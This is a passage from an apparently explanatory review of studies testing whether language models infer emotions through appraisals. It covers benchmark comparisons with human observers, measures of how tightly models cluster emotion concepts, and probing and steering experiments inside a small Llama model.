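| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .357 | .490 | .639 |
| GPT-5.2 | .365 | .556 | .630 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | .430 | .513 | .617 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .395 | .450 | .601 |
| PsyLLM | .349 | .441 | .593 |
| EmoLLaMA | .443 | .224 | .532 |

When scores were averaged over stories, Claude and GPT-5.2 beat the observers on appraisals and negative emotions but trailed them on positive ones. For example, when a writer reported feeling hopeful, observers recognized this 60% of the time, Claude 43% and GPT-5.2 32%. The size of the gap on positive emotions depends on the scoring. When Sun and colleagues pooled all the positive labels instead, Claude scored .535 and the observers .525.

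The models' lead on appraisals is small, and both models and observers make large errors. The figures suggest that errors are given as fractions of the scale's four-point range. If so, Claude's typical error is about 1.4 points and an observer's about 1.6. If writers' ratings of a statement were spread evenly over the five options, answering "neither agree nor disagree" every time would give an error of .354, slightly better than Claude's average. This comparison is rough, because a constant answer does worse where writers favour the extremes. The models may owe part of their lead to more cautious ratings, since this error measure heavily penalises strong answers that turn out wrong. The observers' figure is an average over individuals, and the result from Ruder and colleagues suggests that five of them voting together would do better.

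Many of the stories also state the emotion. One of the chatbot's guiding questions was "How did the situation leave you feeling?", and a writer whose flight to Disneyland Paris was cancelled says they felt "very, very angry and heartbroken". A model can copy those labels and infer blame from the anger, which reverses the order appraisal theory proposes. CAREBench shows that models can produce plausible appraisals, but not that they derive them from what happened and what the writer wanted.

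Sun and colleagues also compared the written answers to the open questions. Two evaluators judged 57% of Claude's and GPT-5.2's answers consistent with the writer's own, against 45% of the observers'. These percentages are rough, because the evaluators agreed with each other on consistency only 62.5% of the time. When they had to choose the single best answer, they picked the observer's slightly more often than any model's. Observers wrote briefly and drew on their own experience, while the models wrote more and tended to exaggerate. For example, when asked whether they felt in control of a basketball game, one fan replied that they were only watching from home, while Claude, answering for the fan, wrote of feeling "completely powerless and frustrated".

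### Is relevance really easier than blame?

According to Sun and colleagues, models judge relevance relatively well and accountability, control and certainty least well. This pattern is less clear when the model errors they published are averaged over the statements within each dimension.

| Dimension | Human observers | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruence | .36 | .32 | .31 | .36 |
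| Relevance | .38 | .35 | .34 | .39 |
| Accountability | .39 | .35 | .39 | .46 |
| Certainty | .40 | .36 | .37 | .46 |
| Control | .41 | .39 | .39 | .46 |

Qwen shows the pattern clearly and GPT-5.2 more weakly, while Claude is as accurate on accountability as on relevance. The success on relevance comes mostly from one statement, "This situation matters to me", on which Claude and GPT-5.2 had errors of .18. Sun and colleagues had asked for emotionally significant events, so nearly every writer agreed with this statement, and a model could score well by always agreeing. Claude's error was .50 on whether the situation related to the writer's goals and plans, its worst result on any statement and worse than the observers' .44. This second statement is closer to what appraisal theorists mean by goal relevance.

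On crowd-enVENT, by contrast, Tak and Gratch found that GPT-4 agreed with writers more about the writer's own responsibility (.66) and other people's (.59) than about goal relevance (.43). Their measure corrects for chance agreement, so agreeing with a statement that almost everyone endorses raises a model's score very little. Whether models seem to judge relevance well therefore depends largely on how researchers ask about it and score the answers.

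The evidence that models have difficulty judging control is more consistent, appearing in the stress questionnaire, the multilingual accounts and CAREBench. People have the same difficulty. Gandhi and colleagues' participants agreed with the majority 86% of the time when inferring what a character wanted, but only 73% when inferring how much control the character felt, where guessing would give 50% in both cases. Models are less consistently weak at judging accountability, but this weakness matters for the four tests because agency separates anger from guilt. GPT-5.2 was less accurate than the observers in judging whether someone else was responsible (.45 against .40) and whether someone had caused the situation intentionally (.43 against .41). Claude was more accurate than the observers on both.

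Sun and colleagues compare the models' profile with child development. They cite a 2025 review by Doan, Ong and Wu, in which children learn early to judge whether an event matters to someone and whether it is what that person wanted. These judgements are enough to tell whether someone is happy or unhappy. Judgements of control and accountability, which help distinguish negative emotions from one another, come later because they require reasoning about causes and other people's intentions. Sun and colleagues suggest that current models may not yet have fully acquired the abilities needed for these finer distinctions.

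The adult observers weaken this comparison. They finished developing long ago, yet they judged control less accurately than congruence, by about the same margin as GPT-5.2 and Claude. A simpler explanation is that a 95-word story usually makes clear whether things went well but often leaves out how much the writer felt able to do about it, which would make control hard for any reader to judge. The developmental account also concerns the order in which abilities appear, while CAREBench tests each finished model once. Researchers could examine the order directly by testing saved copies of one model from successive stages of its training, using stories that give equally clear information about every appraisal.

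### When people disagree

If a model follows appraisal theory, its ratings should reflect the fact that people disagree about the same event. Sun and colleagues had four open models rate each story repeatedly, and checked whether the ratings varied most on the appraisals that the five observers disagreed about most. The rank correlation between the models' variation and the observers' disagreement was .20 for Qwen and between −.06 and .09 for the other three models. Giving the model an observer's age, background and personality made little difference to Qwen and lowered Llama's correlation from .09 to −.06. Adding appraisal reasoning to the prompt helped somewhat more, raising Qwen's correlation to .27.

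One would expect low correlations if these models behave like the average reader that Tak and Gratch describe. Such a model can do well compared with individual observers by giving the most typical appraisal of each event. It will be wrong about the people who saw an event differently, and will be poor at identifying the events where this happens.

### Swapping one person's reasoning for another's

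Sun and colleagues then used disagreement between people to test whether a model's predictions respond to appraisals at all. For each of the 22 statements, they found stories where the writer's and an observer's ratings fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. They gave the model each story twice, first with the writer's answers to the open questions and then with the observer's. They then correlated the change in the model's predictions with the difference between the two people's ratings. A strong positive correlation means that the predictions moved in the right direction, and moved further where the two people disagreed more.

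In the earlier example of the deleted report, the writer might say, "I should have kept a copy," while an observer might say, "Whoever runs the shared drive is to blame." Although the event is the same, a model that responds to appraisals should rate the writer as less responsible when given the observer's explanation, and the emotion it attributes to the writer should shift from guilt towards anger.

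Sun and colleagues found moderate to strong correlations on most statements for the appraisals predicted by Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen. The correlations were weaker for Llama and PsyLLM, and close to zero for EmoLLaMA. Every model except EmoLLaMA also shifted its predicted strength of positive and negative feeling in the right direction, most clearly when the disagreement was about goal congruence. The models' choices of particular emotions correlated most strongly with goal congruence and with how much the event mattered. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen also adjusted their choices of negative emotions to most other appraisals, but all the models adjusted their choices of positive emotions less.

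Llama and PsyLLM had both named negative emotions more accurately than the observers, and PsyLLM had the lowest appraisal error of all six models. Their weak response to the swap shows that accurate predictions do not require much sensitivity to appraisals. Most people whose dog dies are sad, and most people whose flight is cancelled are annoyed, so a model can predict the usual emotion from the type of event and be right most of the time. This fails only for people with an unusual view of what happened, and ordinary stories contain too few of them to lower the score much. The swap keeps the event the same, so a model that relies only on the event gives the same answer before and after it.

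The experiment is a partial version of test 3, which requires that changing an appraisal change the inferred emotion in the predicted way. The swapped text covers all five dimensions at once, so the researchers cannot tell which one caused a change. The text can also state the answer directly. A model that lowers its rating of control after reading "I had no control" shows only that it understood the sentence, and an explanation that mentions being furious reveals the emotion. A weak response might mean only that a small model makes poor use of a longer prompt. Sun and colleagues claim only that the stronger models are sensitive to appraisal information, not that they reason causally from appraisal to emotion.

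## Do models arrange emotions in appraisal space as people do?

Current models arrange emotions in roughly the same way as people, but they appraise different cases of one emotion more alike than people do and keep different emotions further apart. For example, people are sometimes angry when one person is clearly to blame and sometimes when nobody is. A model that rates every case of anger close to the average can match people's average ratings on every appraisal dimension and still have a narrower concept of anger than they do.

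### Averages and spread

Suppose a person and a model each rate, from 1 to 11, how responsible someone else was in four stories about anger and four about guilt.

| | Anger stories | Guilt stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 4, 6, 9, 11 | 1, 3, 6, 8 |
| Model | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 5, 5 |

The person and the model both average 7.5 for anger and 4.5 for guilt, so comparing averages would show perfect agreement. That comparison would miss that a story the person rated 6 could be about either emotion, while each of the model's ratings occurs with only one.

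The Wasserstein distance captures this difference. To compare two sets of stories of the same size, one pairs each story in one set with a story in the other so that the partners' ratings are as close as possible overall. The distance is then

$$W_2(X,Y)=\min_{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-y_{\pi(i)}\rVert^2},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_{\pi(i)}$ are the ratings of two partners, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $\pi$ is a way of pairing the stories. With one appraisal dimension each $x_i$ is a single number, and with 17 dimensions it is a list of 17.

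The between-emotion distance compares the anger stories with the guilt stories, and is 3 for both raters. The within-emotion distance compares two random halves of the stories about one emotion, averaged over many splits, and is 3 for the person and a third of a point for the model. Dividing the between-emotion distance by the within-emotion distance gives a separation ratio of 1 for the person and 9 for the model. The person's ratio of 1 means that their anger stories differ from each other as much as they differ from the guilt stories.

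### The CoRE study

Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Too Categorical to be Human*, measured these distances on CoRE, a benchmark of 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. To build CoRE, they started from experiences that people had reported to Smith and Ellsworth, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write more scenarios, and had human annotators reject or replace unsuitable ones. They revised the study in 2026 with newer models.

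Each prompt asks the reader to imagine that the event recently happened to them and names the emotion they felt. The reader then answers 17 questions from Smith and Ellsworth's study, on topics such as pleasantness, certainty, control, responsibility, fairness and effort. Because the prompt names the emotion, differences in answers across the anger scenarios reflect variety within anger rather than disagreement about which emotion a scenario conveys. Shared scenarios also avoid a problem with remembered experiences, which only the person who had them can appraise first-hand.

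The researchers recruited 72 people in the United States and kept the ratings of 41, after excluding those who failed attention checks or skipped too many scenarios. Each person rated 30 scenarios. The researchers averaged the ratings for each scenario, which came from 3.7 people on average. Eight models rated all 270 scenarios, with a separate prompt for each of the 17 questions.

The averages look reasonable for both people and models. For eight of the twelve emotions that Yeo and Ong's meta-analysis also covers, people's mean profile correlated above .75 with the meta-analysis. The models' associations between appraisals and emotions correlated with its values at .69 on average. People and models differ in the spread around these averages. In the table, F1 measures how well a simple classifier identifies the emotion from the 17 ratings of a scenario it has not seen. The scores are averaged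 over the 15 emotions, and guessing would score .07.

| | Between emotions | Within one emotion | Separation ratio | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | .26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | .80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | .74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 5.43 | 2.26 | 2.40 | .80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.42 | 2.38 | 2.28 | .73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.39 | 2.45 | 2.20 | .71 |
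| Phi-4 | 5.32 | 2.50 | 2.13 | .69 |
| o4-mini | 5.36 | 2.57 | 2.08 | .69 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | .63 |

Every model has a higher ratio than people, and the three newest have the highest. Most of the difference comes from the within-emotion distance. The models' tight clusters and the wide gaps between them are partly the same finding, because the researchers rescaled the ratings on each dimension to have the same overall spread before measuring the distances. In the invented example, rescaling would leave the ratios at 1 and 9 but place the model's two emotions about twice as far apart as the person's.

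The overlap is visible in the classifier's mistakes. From people's ratings, it labelled half of the disgust scenarios as contempt and 47% of the shame scenarios as guilt. From the models' ratings, the figures were 17% and 23%.

### Which appraisals separate the emotions?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also trained classifiers, built from small decision trees, to tell apart each of the 105 possible pairs of emotions. The classifiers averaged 76% accuracy with people's ratings and 94% to 97% with the models', compared with 50% for guessing. The models' ratings also gave better results for emotions of similar valence. For anger and fear, accuracy was 66% with people's ratings and 89% to 97% with the models'. For anger and guilt, it was 77% with people's ratings and at least 99% with every model's. To separate anger from guilt, the classifiers relied mostly on responsibility, control and whether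 the person felt cheated. Models therefore do well on test 2, which requires appraisals to separate emotions of similar valence and arousal, and their ratings separate them more accurately than people's do.

The classifiers also relied on fewer dimensions for the models than for people. If a classifier relies equally on four dimensions, its effective number of dimensions is four, and if it relies almost entirely on one, the number is close to one. The effective number averaged 9.1 for people and between 2.8 and 4.0 for the models. The figure for people is probably too high, because this analysis used individual people's ratings without averaging them, and a classifier has to combine many dimensions when each one is noisy.

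The models separate emotions by agency more than people do. Pleasantness accounts for the largest differences in both people's and models' ratings, followed by effort for people and responsibility for models. In people's ratings, emotions that differ in agency, such as anger and guilt, were 1.06 times as far apart as emotions that share it, which is not a significant difference. In the models' ratings, they were 1.11 to 1.19 times as far apart. Noise in people's ratings is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because pleasant and unpleasant emotions were about as distinct for people (1.45) as for models (1.39 to 1.51).

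On this point, the models match the textbook profiles of anger and guilt more closely than people do. The sharp separation here is compatible with the errors on accountability in the previous section, because a model can represent those profiles and still misidentify whom a particular writer blames.

The researchers then asked people and models directly how important each dimension is for distinguishing two emotions. The models' answers correlated with how well each dimension separated the emotions in their own ratings, with average rank correlations from .24 to .55. For people the correlation was .06, indistinguishable from zero. People may have little insight into their own appraisals, though each pair of emotions had only about five human raters. A rater who answered each scenario largely from general knowledge of what the word "anger" implies would also be expected to show the models'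 consistency.

### Could noise explain the difference?

Averaging the answers of only 3.7 people leaves a good deal of random error, which makes scenarios about the same emotion look more different than they are. This error would make the human ratio too low for reasons unrelated to how people understand emotions. A model that gives one fairly stable answer has much less of this error.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first recalculated the human ratio with fewer raters per scenario. The ratio was 1.09 with one rater and rose to 1.29 with all of them. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of raters gives 1.39, well below the lowest model's 1.90. This estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the number of raters they had.

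The researchers also added random noise to the models' ratings, matched to the uncertainty in the human averages. This lowered the models' ratios to between 1.51 and 1.80, removing more than half of each model's lead over people. All eight models still placed emotions significantly further apart than people did. Seven had significantly less variety within emotions than people in all five repetitions of the procedure, and QwQ did in three. The noise had less effect on the classifier results, where the models kept 65% to 80% of their lead in F1.

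The two controls give such different impressions partly because the same amount of noise widens a tight cluster proportionally more than a loose one. Adding noise is also the harsher test because it treats all disagreement between people as error, when some of it is real. When the researchers split each person's scenarios in half, that person's differences from other raters in one half correlated at .66 with those in the other. Noise probably exaggerates how much more categorical the models are, but it does not explain the whole effect.

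### Do models agree with one another?

Models could each have a narrow concept of anger without sharing the same one. To test whether their concepts were similar, Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured the distance between two models' ratings for the same emotion. For comparison, they randomly divided the people into eight groups 300 times and measured the distance between groups. The average distance was 2.37 between models and 4.14 between groups of people. Models from the same company were not detectably closer than models from different companies, which led the researchers to suspect that the models' ratings are similar because their training text is similar.

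This comparison favours the models, because a group of about five people covers only some of the scenarios. Giving the models equally small sets of scenarios raised the distance between them to 2.77. Adding noise raised it much further, to 3.76, which removes nearly four-fifths of the gap between models and people. The noise was as large as the disagreement among people, which is what the comparison is meant to measure. Even so, the models remained closer to each other than people were on all 15 emotions.

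A simpler measure compares only the order in which raters put the 17 dimensions for each emotion, where 1 means identical orders. Without added noise, the models scored .90 and the groups of people .62. The gap was smallest for happiness (.94 and .84) and largest for disgust (.85 and .38).

A chatbot may answer everyone who reports guilt as if they had the typical kind. If different chatbots share the same typical pattern, someone who feels guilty for an unusual reason will not get a more accurate interpretation by asking another one.

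### Removing the emotion word

The prompts name the emotion, so a model might just reproduce the usual profile of that word. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the models without the word. The models' ratios fell somewhat, to between 1.47 and 2.01, but stayed above the ratio of 1.31 for people, even though people had seen the word.

Without it, the models often read the situation as a different emotion. Another model read their descriptions of how they would feel and judged that they had named the intended emotion 53% of the time on average. The models never described contempt. In the scenarios where they had named the intended emotion, their ratios were 1.51 to 1.85, compared with 1.24 to 1.33 for people on the same scenarios.

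This check makes it unlikely that the word in the prompt is the main cause. It does not show that the models appraise first and infer the emotion afterwards, which test 3 requires. Every prompt began with a question about which emotion the reader would feel, so each model named an emotion before it gave the appraisal rating. The model could still have derived its ratings from the emotion word in its own answer.

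### Personas and perspective

When the researchers told the models that they were from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark or Japan, the ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those given when no nationality was specified. If the uniformity came from a default point of view, asking the models to adopt another one might have removed it.

Personality descriptions had a larger effect. Telling a model that it was, for example, highly neurotic or not very agreeable increased the variety within emotions and lowered the separation ratio. But the ratings as a whole moved further from people's in 81% of the combinations of model and personality.

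Asking about "a person" instead of "you" made the models' emotions slightly more distinct. Several models also rated an unpleasant situation as demanding less effort when it happened to somebody else. Even the "you" version tells the model to imagine being a person who can feel emotions, so these ratings concern an imagined character. They are therefore not evidence for or against test 4, which is about whether a model appraises its own situation.

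### When the categories sharpen

OLMo 3 is a family of open models whose developer releases copies from successive stages of training. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared six copies of the 7-billion-parameter version. They took each rating from the probabilities the model gave to the numbers 1 to 11, rather than from the text it wrote, to avoid penalising early copies that cannot yet follow instructions.

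At the pretraining stage, the variety within emotions was already lower than people's. The distance between emotions was also lower, so the model may have been giving similar answers to many scenarios at that point. That distance grew most during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and Assistant training in which this model learned from text rich in reasoning. Training the model to act as the Assistant then made its choice of number more decisive but hardly changed the arrangement of emotions, so this training was not the source of the model's sharp categories. It is unknown whether the same holds for larger models.

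### Maps from similarity judgements

Appraisal questions limit the answers to dimensions the researchers chose. The preprint *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a task that mentions no dimensions or emotion words. In each trial, a model compared three of 2,180 short video clips and picked the one whose emotional effect differed most from the other two. Qwen2-VL 7B, which can process video, made 7.1 million choices, and Llama 3.1 70B made 5.5 million from written descriptions of the clips. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a different version of the study on 4 December 2026.

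The researchers then assigned each clip a list of 30 numbers, none of them negative, and adjusted the lists to predict the choices. If $x_i$ is the list for clip $i$, the predicted probability that clips $i$ and $j$ belong together and clip $k$ is the odd one out is

$$P=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}.$$

Clips with high numbers in the same positions therefore tend to be grouped together. Each position acts as a dimension. The researchers did not choose these dimensions, and they inferred what each one means from its correlations with people's ratings of the clips on 34 emotion categories and 14 continuous scales.

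Many of the dimensions matched categories, such as adoration for cute animals and triumph for victories, but 15 of Llama's 30 and 13 of Qwen's combined a category with a continuous scale. One of Llama's dimensions corresponded to low control and was high for disasters, so at least one appraisal emerged without anyone asking about it.

The models' maps were also simpler than those from people's ratings. In their preprint, Du and colleagues tested how few of the 30 components each clip needed to keep 95% to 99% of the full set's accuracy in predicting the choices. The average was three or four for Llama, one to four for Qwen, and six to ten for people. This is consistent with CoRE, but Du and colleagues calculated people's choices from earlier ratings instead of asking people to do the task. The larger number for people may partly reflect how many scales they had filled in.

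Five people had watched the same clips in a brain scanner. Qwen's map matched their patterns of brain activity better than the maps from human ratings did in several regions, including one where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, which helps people reason about other minds. It also matched better than Llama's, which suggests that learning from images helps. Du and colleagues argue that rating scales distort how people represent emotion. If so, some of the gap that CoRE found may come from asking people for numbers. Unlike Skerry and Saxe's comparison, however, this one does not isolate appraisals, because the 14 scales mix them with valence and arousal.

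### Families of emotions

People also sort emotions into families, treating rage and irritation, for example, as kinds of anger. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, built trees of such families from three sizes of Llama. The 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions produced more layered trees than the 8-billion-parameter version, and their groups were closer to an emotion wheel that psychologists published in 1987. The shape of a model's tree also predicted how well it recognised emotions.

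A tree shows which emotions are grouped together, but not why. Anger and irritation could share a branch because both involve blame, because both are unpleasant and agitated, or because writers use the words interchangeably, so the result does not favour appraisal theory over its rivals. It does suggest that larger models come closer to psychologists' classification of emotions. But in CoRE, the newest models had the separation ratios furthest from people's, so learning the standard categories better does not necessarily make a model's emotion concepts more like people's.

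## Are appraisals encoded inside a model, and do they determine the emotion it infers?

Researchers can read appraisals from models' activations, and in one small model, changing an appraisal changed the inferred emotion largely as appraisal theory predicts. They have not yet shown that models ordinarily use appraisals to work out the emotion. Most of the published results would look the same if a model recognised anger first and represented blame only as part of what anger means.

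The most direct evidence comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025), which uses probes, patching and steering on the same set of stories.

### Stories, models and labels

The stories come from crowd-enVENT, the collection that Tak and Gratch had used to compare GPT-4 with writers and readers. To build it, Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022, *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*) asked 2,379 people to complete sentences such as "I felt anger when...", for one of 12 emotions or for no particular emotion. Each writer then rated the event from 1 to 5 on 21 appraisal statements, for example that somebody else's behaviour had caused it. When many writers described the same kinds of event, the researchers began to rule out common topics, such as reckless driving for anger and surprise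 parties for surprise. This makes it harder for a model to rely on stock situations. The finished collection has 6,600 stories. Tak and colleagues report 6,800 stories and 23 appraisals, but their appendix lists 21 appraisals.

The researchers tested ten models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each prompt contained two solved examples, the birth of a child labelled "joy" and the death of a dog labelled "sadness", followed by a story for the model to label. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, rarely produced the writer's word for the emotion when it could answer freely, so the researchers compared only the probabilities of the 13 labels in the data. Measured this way, the models agreed with the writer at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers and about 7% for guessing.

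All the later analyses use only the stories that a model had labelled correctly, at least 2,700 per model. This is a sensible way to study how a model reaches a right answer, but it favours typical cases. A model is more likely to mislabel a story by someone who felt guilty for an unusual reason, and that story is then excluded. As a result, appraisals and emotions are probably more closely associated in the remaining stories than in life.

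### Where the emotion appears

Tak and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict the emotion label from the activation at the last token, just before the model answers. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers of all ten models and levelled off around the middle. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, it levelled off by layer 10.

To find which parts of the model put the emotion at the last token, the researchers patched that token's activations from one story into another with a different emotion. A patch succeeded if the model then gave the first story's emotion. Patching the whole residual stream worked from about the middle layer onwards. Patching only the attention output worked in a narrow band of middle layers, 9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B, and patching the output of the feed-forward networks worked in slightly later layers. Each patch covered five neighbouring layers,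 which makes the location somewhat imprecise, but in Llama the peak stayed at layer 10 when they patched three layers or one.

They propose that attention in these layers gathers emotional information from the story and brings it to the last token, where the small networks process it further. Consistent with this, layer 9 is the first at which attention from the last token goes mainly to emotionally important words, and deleting attention's contribution at layer 10 lowered accuracy sharply, while deleting it in later layers made little difference. When the model instead had to repeat the first word of the story, in a task with the same format, the last layers mattered most, so the middle layers are not most important for every question in this format.

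Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, found that emotion information influences the answer in later layers. They studied seven models of 2 to 12 billion parameters on 9,870 texts, some of them from crowd-enVENT. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into a few active components called features, to find the features that affect each emotion label. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting these features in the earliest layers where they occur changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers, while deleting them in the final layers changed up to about 80%. The two findings are compatible because Tak and colleagues replaced whole activations, while Shu and colleagues removed only a handful of features from each layer. If emotion information is spread over many features in the middle of the model and concentrated in a few near the end, replacing whole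 activations would affect the answer in both places, but removing a few features would do so only near the end.

Neither result is evidence for or against appraisals. A patch that changes the inferred emotion from fear to joy carries over whatever the model has encoded about the other story, which could be appraisals, an emotion label already inferred, or both.

### Reading the appraisals

To look for appraisals, Tak and colleagues trained a separate probe for each one in Llama 3.2 1B. For appraisal $a$ and activation $h$, the predicted rating is

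$$\hat{r}_a = v_a\cdot h + b_a,$$

where the weights $v_a$ then serve as the appraisal vector. The probes predicted ratings poorly in the early layers and much better from the middle onwards, with no significant improvement after layer 10. They did so on stories held back from training, as test 1 requires.

Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, provide some evidence that larger models encode appraisals. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 1,400 people's accounts of buying and using products, and asked whether each account seemed trustworthy. Although the question was not about emotion, linear probes recovered many of the 20 appraisals the writers had reported. The probes did well on fairness, certainty, goal relevance and the writer's own responsibility, and worse on difficulty and control by circumstances. Control is also the appraisal that models most consistently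 misjudge in their answers. The probe scores are probably somewhat too high, because each is the highest score from any attention head in any layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so the best one will do well partly by luck.

Researchers can predict appraisal ratings from a model's activations, but a probe might be detecting the emotion instead. If writers of anger stories usually rate other people's responsibility high and writers of guilt stories rate it low, a probe could predict those ratings fairly well from a model that represented only "anger" and "guilt". Tak and colleagues do not report how much better their probes predict the ratings than the emotion label alone does. This comparison matters more because Troiano and colleagues, who collected the stories, gave writers an emotion before asking them to choose a matching event and then rate the appraisals. Someone asked for an example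 of anger may have searched their memory for a person to blame.

Comparing cases of fear, such as an attack and a storm, would be more informative. Crowd-enVENT has suitable stories, including "A housemate came at me with a knife", whose writer gave the highest rating to other people's responsibility for the event. Until someone reports such a comparison, test 1 is met only in the literal sense that the readings predict ratings of new text.

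### Do appraisal and emotion vectors line up?

The emotion probes also have weights, one vector $w_e$ for each emotion $e$. Tak and colleagues compared these with the appraisal vectors by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(a,e)=\frac{v_a\cdot w_e}{\lVert v_a\rVert\,\lVert w_e\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are at right angles. The paper makes this comparison for pleasantness and for "other-agency", which is how far somebody else caused the event. In every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the pattern was what a psychologist would expect, but it was strongest in the early layers and faded almost to zero by the last. The paper concludes that appraisals provide a foundation for the model's emotion representations, and that the two separate as the model turns to producing its answer.

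The probes predict appraisals least accurately in the early layers, which makes this conclusion less certain. A vector that barely predicts an appraisal's rating is poor evidence of how the model represents that appraisal, regardless of what the vector aligns with.

The alignment may come partly from the ratings rather than the model. Suppose every anger story had an other-agency rating of 5 and every other story a rating of 1. The rating would then equal 1 plus 4 times a marker that is 1 for anger stories and 0 for the rest. A probe fitted by least squares to the ratings would have four times the weights of one fitted to the marker, so the cosine between them would be 1 in every layer, even if the activations were random numbers. Real ratings vary within an emotion, and the emotion probes are classifiers, so the relation is only approximate, but the same effect could still produce plausible-looking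 alignment in layers that contain little usable information. Researchers could check for this by randomly reassigning the emotion labels and ratings to different stories, keeping each label with its ratings. Any alignment that remained would have to come from the ratings.

### Removing what appraisals share

Steering is better evidence because it tests whether a vector affects the answer. But appraisal vectors overlap, and adding the one for other-agency may also change how pleasant the event seems. Tak and colleagues therefore calculated a unique effect vector for each appraisal, which removes whatever its vector shares with the others. If $V_{-a}$ is a matrix with the other appraisal vectors as its columns, then

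$$z_a=(I-P_{-a})\,v_a,\qquad P_{-a}=V_{-a}\left(V_{-a}^{\top}V_{-a}\right)^{-1}V_{-a}^{\top}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $P_{-a}$ gives the part of $v_a$ that is a linear combination of the other vectors. Subtracting that part from $v_a$ gives $z_a$, which is at right angles to all the other vectors.

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, the pleasantness vector is $(1, 0)$, and the other-agency vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The part of other-agency that lies along pleasantness is $(0.6, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0, 0.8)$. Rescaling that to a length of 1 gives the unique effect vector, $(0, 1)$.

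Suppose a researcher steers with a strength of 2. Using the original other-agency vector adds $(1.2, 1.6)$ to the activation. This raises the other-agency reading by $0.6\times1.2+0.8\times1.6=2$, but it also raises the pleasantness reading by 1.2. Using the unique effect vector instead adds $(0, 2)$, which raises the other-agency reading by 1.6 and leaves the pleasantness reading unchanged. The researcher can therefore change one appraisal while holding the others fixed, as test 3 requires, at least at the layer where they intervene. Later layers can still change the estimate of pleasantness in response.

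### Steering agency and pleasantness

Tak and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B with these vectors, rescaled to length 1, and counted how often the model chose each emotion across all the stories. They added a vector to raise an appraisal and subtracted it to lower one. To change two appraisals at once, they added or subtracted both vectors and removed only what the two vectors shared with the appraisals they wanted to keep fixed. The table shows the results around layer 9.

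| Pleasantness | Other-agency | Emotions that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Raised | Anger |
| Unchanged | Lowered | Guilt |
| Raised | Unchanged | Joy and pride |
| Lowered | Unchanged | Sadness, guilt and anger |
| Raised | Raised | Joy |
| Raised | Lowered | Pride, with no joy remaining |
| Lowered | Raised | Anger |
| Lowered | Lowered | Guilt and fear, with no anger remaining |

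The main text of the study attributes the rise in pride to raising both appraisals. This seems to be a mistake, because the appendix reports pride without joy when other-agency goes down, and a figure caption reports joy when both appraisals go up. The appendix's version is also more plausible psychologically, since people are proud of what they did themselves.

The researchers also changed pleasantness and predictability together. Making pleasant events less predictable turned pride into surprise, and making unpleasant events less predictable increased fear relative to anger. The second result fits the link between fear and uncertainty that Ellsworth and Smith predicted and the meta-analysis found.

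These results are relevant to test 2, which is whether appraisals separate emotions that valence and arousal do not. In this model, agency plays some of the role that appraisal theorists give it. Lowering other-agency in unpleasant stories made both guilt and fear more common. Someone who favours the circumplex could argue that the agency vector is really an arousal vector, since anger is more agitated than guilt and arousal isn't among the 21 appraisals. But arousal alone would not explain the increase in fear, which is about as agitated as anger.

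It is hard to say how much appraisals determine the emotion a model infers, because these results come from a single model with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than the chatbots people use. The results are also totals over all the stories, so they show that anger became more common, but not that the same stories changed from guilt to anger while sad stories stayed sad. Tak and colleagues also don't compare the shifts with those from random vectors of the same length, although random vectors would be unlikely to produce shifts that match the theory.

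Steering also worked only near one depth. In the early layers it could have the opposite of the intended effect, so that raising pleasantness made joy and pride less common. In the late layers its effects were weak. Tak and colleagues suggest that the middle layers overwrite early changes, and that late changes have little effect because appraisal and emotion vectors no longer overlap in those layers.

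### Why a good probe may steer badly

Another possible cause of the narrow range of layers is that Tak and colleagues used the same weights to read an appraisal and to change it. The best vector for reading a property is often not the best for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

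The simplest steering vector is the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, the average activation for one group of texts minus the average for the other. A probe has to classify individual texts, so it gives less weight to numbers in the activation that vary a lot within each group. Suppose that stories in which someone else is to blame differ from the rest by $(2, 1)$ on average, and that within each group the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. If the two vary independently, the best probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives $(0.5, 4)$. It weights the second number eight times as heavily as the first, although the groups differ more in the first. Adding this vector to a text's activation would produce an activation unlike that of a typical story about blame.

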